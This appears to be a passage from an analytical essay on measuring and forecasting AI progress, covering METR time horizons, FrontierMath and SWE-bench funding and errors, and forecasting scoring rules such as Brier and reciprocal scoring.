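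Human completion times, even when measured, may not be a uniform scale of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, while elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons rose through much of the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may have made progress in those years look faster than it was, but this would not explain growth from one hour to ten.

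### What others leave out when they quote it

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) summarized the first result as a doubling of the time horizon every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a report on METR's latest update, stated that the original chart had shown a doubling every four months, giving the possible recent rate in place of the measured long-run one. The same report, which summarized an MIT Technology Review article, mentioned that people often misinterpreted the chart.

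Summaries of the horizon also tend to omit the success rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a page where the research organization Epoch AI republishes the figures, describes a model's horizon as the length of the longest task it can complete, before explaining the logistic fit correctly. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* accurately labels its chart as showing a 50% success rate but then sums it up as the length of software work that AI can complete "reliably", though an assistant that fails half the time is not reliable in the ordinary sense. The business press sometimes kept the caveats. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gave the different scores, explained why they differed, and noted that a horizon is not a running time.

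Governments and labs mostly quote the trend. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, put the doubling time at roughly four months and concluded that, if the trend held, AI could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. Such tasks are far longer than METR could test. On 8 May METR had added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

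Others have used the trend to estimate horizons for models that METR has not measured. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb in which five extra points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate uses METR's unit, but it depends on Anthropic's scores and assumes that the past relationship between index scores and horizons still holds. Forecasters have also used the trend as a main input when predicting when AI will automate research.

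### Objections and METR's replies

Critics often object that METR's tasks come almost entirely from software. METR agrees that the figure does not cover all intellectual work, and it has tested other tasks, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and warned that much of the data was less robust than in the original study. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. This reply supports the claim that AI is improving in many fields, but gives no reason to apply a software horizon to, say, a lawyer's work.

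Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. They also resemble the work of a new employee more than the work of someone who knows the project. Kwa and colleagues tested this on changes to METR's own software, where outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. A task rated at two hours for a newcomer might therefore take an experienced maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes.

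Naam argues that data from inside the labs contradict the chart. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The horizons he derives from the Epoch index are 41 and 33 times longer. Those are extrapolations, but on METR's own chart Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of four hours, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The difference METR reported between contractors and maintainers is large enough to account for that gap. Naam has therefore shown that people misread the hours on the chart, which METR had also warned about, but not that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

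His claim that progress inside the labs is slower is more serious. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's November update on AI's contribution to its own research, reports that success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. A rough fit of METR's kind of curve to these four numbers puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours and 13 minutes in October, which means it doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend. The same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so it hardly moved. The 80% figures are less certain because they are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than the ones OpenAI reported, but they fit Naam's account. AI at OpenAI may have become much better at sometimes completing long tasks but only slightly better at reliably completing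 short ones.

This affects METR's defence of the 50% bar. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which grew at nearly the same rate as the 50% horizons in the original study, doubling every 204 days. It expects the same trend at higher success rates, but it does not report a 99% horizon because that would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. These are good practical reasons, but METR's expectation about the trend comes from its own tasks, and OpenAI's figures suggest that it may not hold for real work. Among tasks rated between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon does not mean even odds on every task.

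METR has readily conceded that it has too few long tasks. In February 2026 it reported that models had nearly saturated even the larger set, leaving few tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart. Its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), raised the same problem again. According to Newsroom America, METR added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. METR's staff judged none of the new evaluations designed by models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the broader tests but thought much more work was needed.

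As time horizons grow, METR is likely to depend more on estimates of how long tasks take people, because paying several skilled people to spend a month each on the same task would be very expensive. Open-ended work also needs a person to judge it, which makes results harder to compare than when scoring is automatic.

### Access, money and the right to publish

METR, which accepts donations, evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic, so it had no fee to lose by reaching an unwelcome conclusion. But METR needs the labs' permission to test a model before release. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access, and METR tested the model on five tasks. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which Anthropic printed in its system card. METR stated that it had not checked whether the model complied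 with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, though a reader who sees METR's name in the card could easily assume that it had.

In late 2025 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR disclosed at the top of its report that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR found a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, in line with the trend, and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. The approval requirement gave OpenAI the power to block findings it disliked, though that does not make these findings wrong. At about the same time METR announced that it would work with AI companies on regular assessments of the risk of losing control of their systems, which require even closer access.

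METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Naam reports that METR estimated Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say whether they depended on the missing evidence. It added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Naam called the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress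 soon.

METR's ordinary horizons for public models are easier to check. It publishes its analysis code and raw data, so Fithian could recalculate its results and question one of its assumptions. He could not check everything, because METR keeps some of its tasks private, presumably so that developers cannot train models on them. For the Anthropic assessment, outsiders have only METR's description of the evidence it saw.

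## FrontierMath and SWE-bench: who pays for, corrects and retires a benchmark

METR decides which of its tasks to keep private. Epoch AI, which republishes METR's horizons, gave up much of that control over FrontierMath, its advanced mathematics benchmark, because OpenAI paid for the problems and owns them. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring answers, so that people can compare models on the same work. Anyone can download SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks that OpenAI helped build and later told people to stop using.

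### From a score to a claim about risk

A model taking FrontierMath can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. Under the scoring rule in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing one earns none. Nobody grades the reasoning. People who read the score as a measure of mathematical ability therefore assume that the stored answers are correct, that the model had not seen them, and that problems with a checkable final answer are a fair guide to the rest of mathematics.

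Inferring risk from ability requires further assumptions. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks meant to measure safety. Of these, 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass and failure rates, and only 36 benchmarks distinguished more severe harms from less severe ones. Two systems with similar scores can differ about tenfold in the risk they pose, depending on how often their users ask for something dangerous.

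Ability still matters to risk, because a model that cannot design a weapon cannot help anyone design one. Yu and colleagues note that, by this reasoning, GPT-5 may be a worse model than GPT-2 even though it does better on ordinary tests. Mathematics and programming are not dangerous in themselves, but AI research depends on both, and OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as one of its three severe risks. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that governments watch scores on privately held benchmarks, alongside METR's time horizons, for signs of sudden change.

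### OpenAI's part in FrontierMath

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or use shared online editors. Ars Technica reported that the questions would stay unpublished so that AI companies could not train on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed it had scored about 25% on the benchmark. In the fifth version of its paper, posted the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". The first four versions had not mentioned the company.

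In January 2025 the LessWrong user Meemi argued in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that many contributors had not known OpenAI was paying for the benchmark. TechCrunch reported the complaint in *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025). It quoted Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, who said six contributors had been unaware of OpenAI's exclusive access.

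Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and it had the solutions to all but a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before the launch of o3. OpenAI, whose models FrontierMath would measure, could therefore decide when the public learned that it had paid for the benchmark, and the news came out alongside its own record score.

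In a report that language models drafted and people checked, Sarma and colleagues write that the funding and the access both became public on the day of the o3 announcement. By Epoch's account, only the partnership became public that day, and readers learned who held the answers a month later.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to Meemi that this had been a mistake. He said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funder's identity and access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. But in a later account, Epoch added that the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch was responsible for telling only some of them.

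### What an answer key is worth

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Several commenters on Meemi's post thought this agreement didn't cover the main use of an answer key. A lab that has the key can score dozens of experimental models in-house and keep only the changes that raise the score, without training on the problems. Without the key, it would get a score only when Epoch tested a finished model. Sarma and colleagues describe the general danger as a variant of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it.

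One commenter wrote that some contributors had probably hoped to build a warning sign for dangerous abilities and had instead given a lab a number to push up. Another thought the value of informing the public outweighed any such effect. Who is right depends on how scarce good tests are inside the labs, which outsiders can hardly judge.

Exclusive access also made OpenAI's own scores hard to verify. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the 25% for o3 was legitimate, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had done its own evaluation. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that OpenAI claimed its next model, o3-mini, solved over 32% of the problems, while Epoch's own test gave 11%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers innocent explanations for the gap. OpenAI may have given its model better tools or more computing time, and it used an earlier set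 of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

The problems Epoch held back allow a partial check for contamination. If OpenAI's models had benefited from the answer key, they should do worse on problems where OpenAI lacks it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports GPT-5.4 Pro's results on Tiers 1–3, the original set, and Tier 4, a later set of research-level problems.

| | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch withholds the solutions |
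|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. On Tier 4 the model did better on the withheld problems, the opposite of what cheating would produce. So did GPT-5 Pro, an earlier model; Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* records that five of the eight problems it solved came from the withheld set. On Tiers 1–3 the model did worse on the withheld problems, but there were only 53 of them, and a rough calculation puts the true difference anywhere from 5 points in favour of the withheld problems to 25 points against them. The check makes large-scale cheating unlikely, but it could easily miss the modest advantage a lab would get from using the benchmark to guide its research.

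A rival's success is better evidence that the benchmark was not rigged. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's model scored 88% on Tier 4, compared with about 75% for OpenAI's.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

Epoch AI had reported that second reviews of a random sample of FrontierMath problems found errors in about one in 20, a rate it compared to that of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. On 11 May 2026 it announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers checked the flagged problems, and on 12 June Epoch released a second version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

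The first estimate was too low by a factor of about eight. Expert mathematicians had checked those problems too, so they must have missed most of the errors. By 2026 AI models were presumably good enough at the problems that a confident answer that differed from the stored one was worth investigating.

Errors in an answer key lower scores because the software marks correct answers wrong. In January 2026 Epoch found that its grader was rejecting right answers to one Tier 4 problem, and it credited five OpenAI models with solving it. According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the June correction raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models much the same. The errors therefore mattered little to anyone comparing models. But people who used FrontierMath to show what AI could not yet do had underestimated the models, which is the more dangerous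 mistake when a benchmark serves as a warning sign.

Keeping the problems secret kept them out of training data, but it also prevented outside mathematicians from finding the mistakes. For a year and a half, Epoch and OpenAI were the only organizations with the answers.

The corrected Tier 4 was useful for about three months. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the company's new model "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score". The second version has 41 private problems in that tier, so 98% means that Astra solved 40 of them. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. The 98% score had already left Epoch little room to conclude otherwise.

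### OpenAI retires a benchmark it helped to make

SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton published in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real problems that users reported in open-source software. The model's changes to the code have to pass automatic tests. In August 2024 OpenAI worked with those researchers to release SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. OpenAI wanted it partly for its own risk assessments, in which it treated the ability to program without help as a sign of dangerous autonomy.

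On 23 February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and abandoned the benchmark. According to The Decoder and Epoch's page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI looked where faults were most likely. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Each fault makes the other worse, because a model that has memorised the official fix can pass an unfair test that a model solving the problem without it would fail.

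OpenAI produced these numbers itself. Epoch rated the benchmark "Flawed" on 3 September, which supports OpenAI's verdict but doesn't confirm its percentage. But the tasks and tests are public, so any competent programmer can repeat the audit of the 138 tasks, which no outsider can do with FrontierMath. That openness also let the tasks leak into training data.

OpenAI had recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI produced. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation as well.

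OpenAI had something to gain from the retirement. Epoch's index of coding benchmarks, as summarized in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, showed in May 2026 that Anthropic's models did better at software engineering than their general ability would predict, and worse at mathematics. In September Astra led on mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software. OpenAI thus paid for a mathematics test, where its own models were strong, and withdrew its support from software tests, where Anthropic's were. This is weak evidence about motive, because unfair tests are a fault whoever points them out and Anthropic's lead in coding also shows on other benchmarks. Still, the audit would carry more weight if a body with no model to sell had done it.

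### What the money bought

One of the five traits Foucault gives the political economy of truth is a constant "economic and political incitement" to produce truth. For FrontierMath, the economic demand came first. AI labs need hard problems to steer their research and advertise the results. Governments and the public want to know how close AI is to dangerous abilities, but they did not commission the benchmark's 300 problems. Epoch says it approached several possible funders before it settled on OpenAI. One LessWrong commenter estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which a frontier lab can afford much more easily than a small non-profit can.

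Epoch argues that this money paid for a better test than anyone else was offering, which is probably true. Problems that take a specialist hours or days to solve are expensive to write, and models already scored near the top on most easier benchmarks. Epoch also found and published its own errors, which few outsiders could have caught, though this somewhat hurt its reputation. Its record on funding is worse, because it explained who held the answers only after an outsider complained.

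The defence justifies taking the money but not the terms. OpenAI could have paid for the problems without owning them, without exclusive access and without a say over when Epoch named it. Epoch's later work shows that other terms were available. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, paid for an evaluation of its Grok 4 model, Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and promised to publish the results whatever they were. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4. Epoch's *FrontierMath* announcement of 27 January 2026, which introduced 14 unsolved research problems, names the funder in its first line, the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences. Epoch sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions to those problems, and has committed to uniform terms and to selling "not exclusively to any entity". Labs are the most likely customers, so their money still matters, but no lab can buy an advantage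 over the others.

Epoch went further with FrontierMath Erdős, a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). No one can own the answer key, because nobody knew the answers when Epoch chose the problems. A model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check each step, and Epoch has published all of its code. In the first run, Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. Epoch complained that AI companies had disclosed little about how they obtained their own, more impressive results in mathematics. But Epoch tested a pre-release version of Astra, which only OpenAI could supply.

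## Forecasting platforms and the status of a probability

A benchmark score shows what a model can do now, but many claims about AI risk concern the future, such as when machines will match human experts or how likely AI is to kill everyone by 2100. Nobody can test these claims today, so people who want a number to cite turn to forecasters. Some use Metaculus, where anyone can enter a probability. Others use expert panels, such as those of the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

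### How a guess becomes a number that people cite

A forecast needs a question that someone can eventually answer, and resolution criteria that fix in advance what will count as an answer. A question that a user named Anthony opened in January 2020, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), shows how much depends on these criteria. Forecasters give a date by which one AI system will be able to do four things:

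- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, which means persuading judges in conversation that it is human;
- solve Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a word such as "it" refers to;
- match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

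The system must also be unified, so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem.

A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do an office job. It could also do most office jobs and fail, because a frontier model has probably been trained on more than ten SAT exams and labs rarely disclose their training data. Metaculus had earlier called the same question *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, so people who quoted its median then were quoting a date for "AGI". A second, stricter question, on the first "general AI system", requires general robotic abilities and a two-hour Turing test in which judges actively try to unmask the machine. The platform's administrators decide whether the test is well designed.

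Wording strongly affects the answers. Sarma and colleagues report a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different framings of the same definition shifted estimates by 10 to 15 years.

Some dangers are hard to define in a forecasting question. For a study of disagreements about AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute wanted to use the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent dystopia and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Its researchers could not write satisfactory criteria for those parts, so they used extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", which they defined as a world economy below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, for at least a million years. A future in which AI systems rule over a large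 and prosperous humanity would not count.

Metaculus combines people's forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. A few extreme forecasts can't easily shift the median, and it usually beats most of the individual forecasters. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that many tournament questions hide the median at first because copying it would earn a decent score. Finally, a record of how past forecasts turned out lets a stranger trust the median without following anybody's reasoning.

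### Why it pays to report one's real probability

The best-known way to keep that record is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where *p* is the probability the forecaster stated and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50% always scores 0.25.

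Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance of happening. If she reports 80%, her score will be 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, so her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. She might try to look more confident.

| She reports | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Score she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
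| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

Someone who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). She cannot change the second term, so she minimizes her expected score by reporting exactly what she believes, which makes the first term zero. Statisticians call a rule proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score. A rule that awarded her points equal to the probability she gave the actual outcome would not be proper. If she believed 80%, she would expect 0.68 points for reporting 80% and 0.80 for reporting 100%.

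Metaculus uses another proper rule, based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong.

Prizes can undermine the incentive to report honest probabilities. Sempere and Lawsen argued in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that Metaculus tournaments, which paid the top few places, gave forecasters a reason to distort their probabilities and withhold information. Reporting a more extreme probability than she believes lowers a forecaster's average score but improves her chance of finishing first. Metaculus changed its prize formula in March 2024 and calls the new one "effectively proper" for the top quarter of forecasters in a tournament with enough independent questions.

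### Questions that nobody can score

Scoring a forecast requires an outcome and someone alive to record it. If a forecaster believes that AI has a 6% chance of causing human extinction, she can receive a score only if extinction does not happen. Her score is then p², where p is the probability she reported and lower scores are better, so she does best by reporting zero. Betting real money does not solve the problem, because nobody could collect on a bet that extinction will happen. A commenter on *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, an essay by the head of the risk-monitoring organization Sentinel, had seen people bet against extinction with the words "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead".

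Forecasts of rare but survivable disasters are also hard to score. A forecaster who believes the probability is 6% but reports 1% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0025, while one who believes 80% but reports 50% worsens hers by 0.09. By a rough calculation, it would take several hundred independent questions to show that a forecaster who said 6% was more accurate than one who said 1%.

Most forecasts about advanced AI could eventually be checked against events, but not soon. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field. Forecasters' track records therefore come from short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares the forecasts of AI models and people. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, only a fraction of its questions have resolved, mostly those with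 the shortest horizons. Good Judgment sells the forecasts of skilled humans, so it has an interest in showing what the comparison leaves out, but questions with short horizons would resolve first in any case.

### Predicting the other panel

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict one another. Organizers divide skilled forecasters into separate groups, and each person tries to predict the median forecast of another group. The organizers can score the answers as soon as everyone has finished, even if the event lies a century away.

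The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* described reciprocal scoring as a Schelling point, the answer that people who can't confer will each expect the others to choose. If everyone expects the others to try hard, that answer is naturally the most accurate one available, but forecasters could also settle on a different one. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie guessing how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if they agree. All three could win by writing down zero without doing any research. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always researches the question properly, and that careful research leads to the same answer, their best choice is to do the research too.

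Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose outcomes could be checked. In June 2021 they recruited 1,479 people online to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, the weather and oil prices, and kept 1,284 of them. One group competed for prizes for accuracy against the real outcomes. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. In a third group, prizes went to randomly drawn winners. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for people scored on outcomes, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring on outcomes but still better than the lottery. The superforecasters did better than all three groups on the main measure, at −0.87.

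This is good evidence that people work about as hard to match a strong panel as to match reality, but it does not show that the panel will be right. The researchers had picked the superforecasters in the experiment for their accuracy on similar questions, and the superforecasters were themselves competing to predict real outcomes only weeks away, whereas nobody has such a panel for extinction.

The researchers discussed four other weaknesses. Forecasters might expect the other group to be biased and copy the bias. They might ignore a fact that they think only they know, though this matters less in a large group. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. Forecasters might also be lazy, or collude with a friend on the other team. The researchers proposed remedies for each weakness, such as anonymous teams and outside judges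 for the written reasoning.

None of these remedies deals with a mistake that both groups share. If two panels both think an AI breakthrough very unlikely, a member who correctly believes it is coming will score better by reporting a low probability.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks*, it brought together 80 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters whose records came from short-run questions. Participants worked in teams, answered 172 questions, and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The organizers hoped to learn whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

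Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organizers planned to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce good joint predictions, but the two groups mostly failed to converge. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) puts the typical estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts, with the widest gap on AI. The organizers were puzzled that months of debate and millions of words had not brought the groups together.

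Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall, so an outsider can't use that result to choose between them. Even a clear difference would have been weak evidence about whose forecasts for 2100 to trust, since skill at forecasting three years ahead may not carry over to forecasting a century ahead.

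Both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Under reciprocal scoring, a participant who had confidently predicted the gold medal would have scored badly whichever group's forecast she had to match.

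### A panel that votes on whether AGI has arrived

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, repeatedly surveys computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers, together with superforecasters and members of the public. The panel's founding paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Most forecasts still fell far short of what the heads of AI labs were predicting. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, neither of which a median shows.

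The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts that the institute's panel made in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercial AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

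People who quote 2050 alone leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Combining the expert medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, with arrival becoming more likely than not by the later 2050s. These figures are rough because medians from different answers do not combine exactly.

LEAP panelists also decide the outcome of the AGI question. They forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. This avoids arguments over borderline systems, but the result then depends only on the panel's opinion, and future panelists may be slow to recognise AGI or quick to declare it.

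The same device caused confusion in the panel's first results. The institute had asked what share of panelists would choose each of three scenarios as the best match for AI in 2030, and then presented the answers as probabilities. An expected share can differ widely from a probability. If everyone is sure that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid progress", the expected share is 23%, but the chance that most panelists will choose it is zero. After a reader objected, the institute restored the original wording in its report.

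LEAP has already found that its experts tend to underestimate progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that benchmark results had outpaced most of the panel's forecasts. In the spring 2026 survey, panelists forecast how long METR's longest time horizon at 80% success would be by the end of the year, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon it then estimated at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the growth that the experts had expected over eight months had occurred in under three weeks.

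Such errors are a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but they can't be used to calculate a better date. The panel defines AGI in terms of useful work, and METR's own comparison of contractors and maintainers suggests that progress on benchmarks can outpace progress on useful work. The panel's views have shifted a little with experience. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both the first survey and this one, the expected impact of AI by 2040, on a ten-point scale of technological importance, rose in nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

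### The Metaculus dates of 2025 and 2026

On Metaculus the expected date of weakly general AI moved later over the same period.

| Date | Median for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 |

Much of this change may come from the passage of time rather than a loss of confidence in AI. At the end of August 2025, Metaculus showed a 25% chance that the event would happen before 9 January 2026. That day passed and the question stayed open. Removing that quarter of the probability from the August forecast, and changing nothing else, would put the new median between April 2027 and June 2030, or around late 2028 if the probability were spread evenly between those dates. The July 2026 forecast was close to that.

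The date did not move earlier despite a year of fast progress, perhaps because the remaining obstacles lie in the question's criteria. They call for one system that masters Montezuma's Revenge and has seen almost no SAT exams, and no lab gains much by building that. For the stricter question on general AI, the median forecast was September 2032 in March 2026 and October 2032 in July. Those dates are at least 15 years earlier than LEAP's, but the definitions and the forecasters differ. Metaculus takes forecasts from volunteers, who probably include more people already convinced that AI matters.

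### A market for the truth?

Foucault called the eighteenth-century market a site of veridiction because officials could check their policies against a price that no official had set. A forecasting platform resembles it in some ways. Nobody at Metaculus chooses the median forecast, and a minister who calls a danger negligible can be confronted with a figure that thousands of people produced. The platform's resolution criteria also determine which statements about the future can turn out true or false, as Foucault said such rules do. They cover predictions of a million-year collapse but not of a comfortable dystopia.

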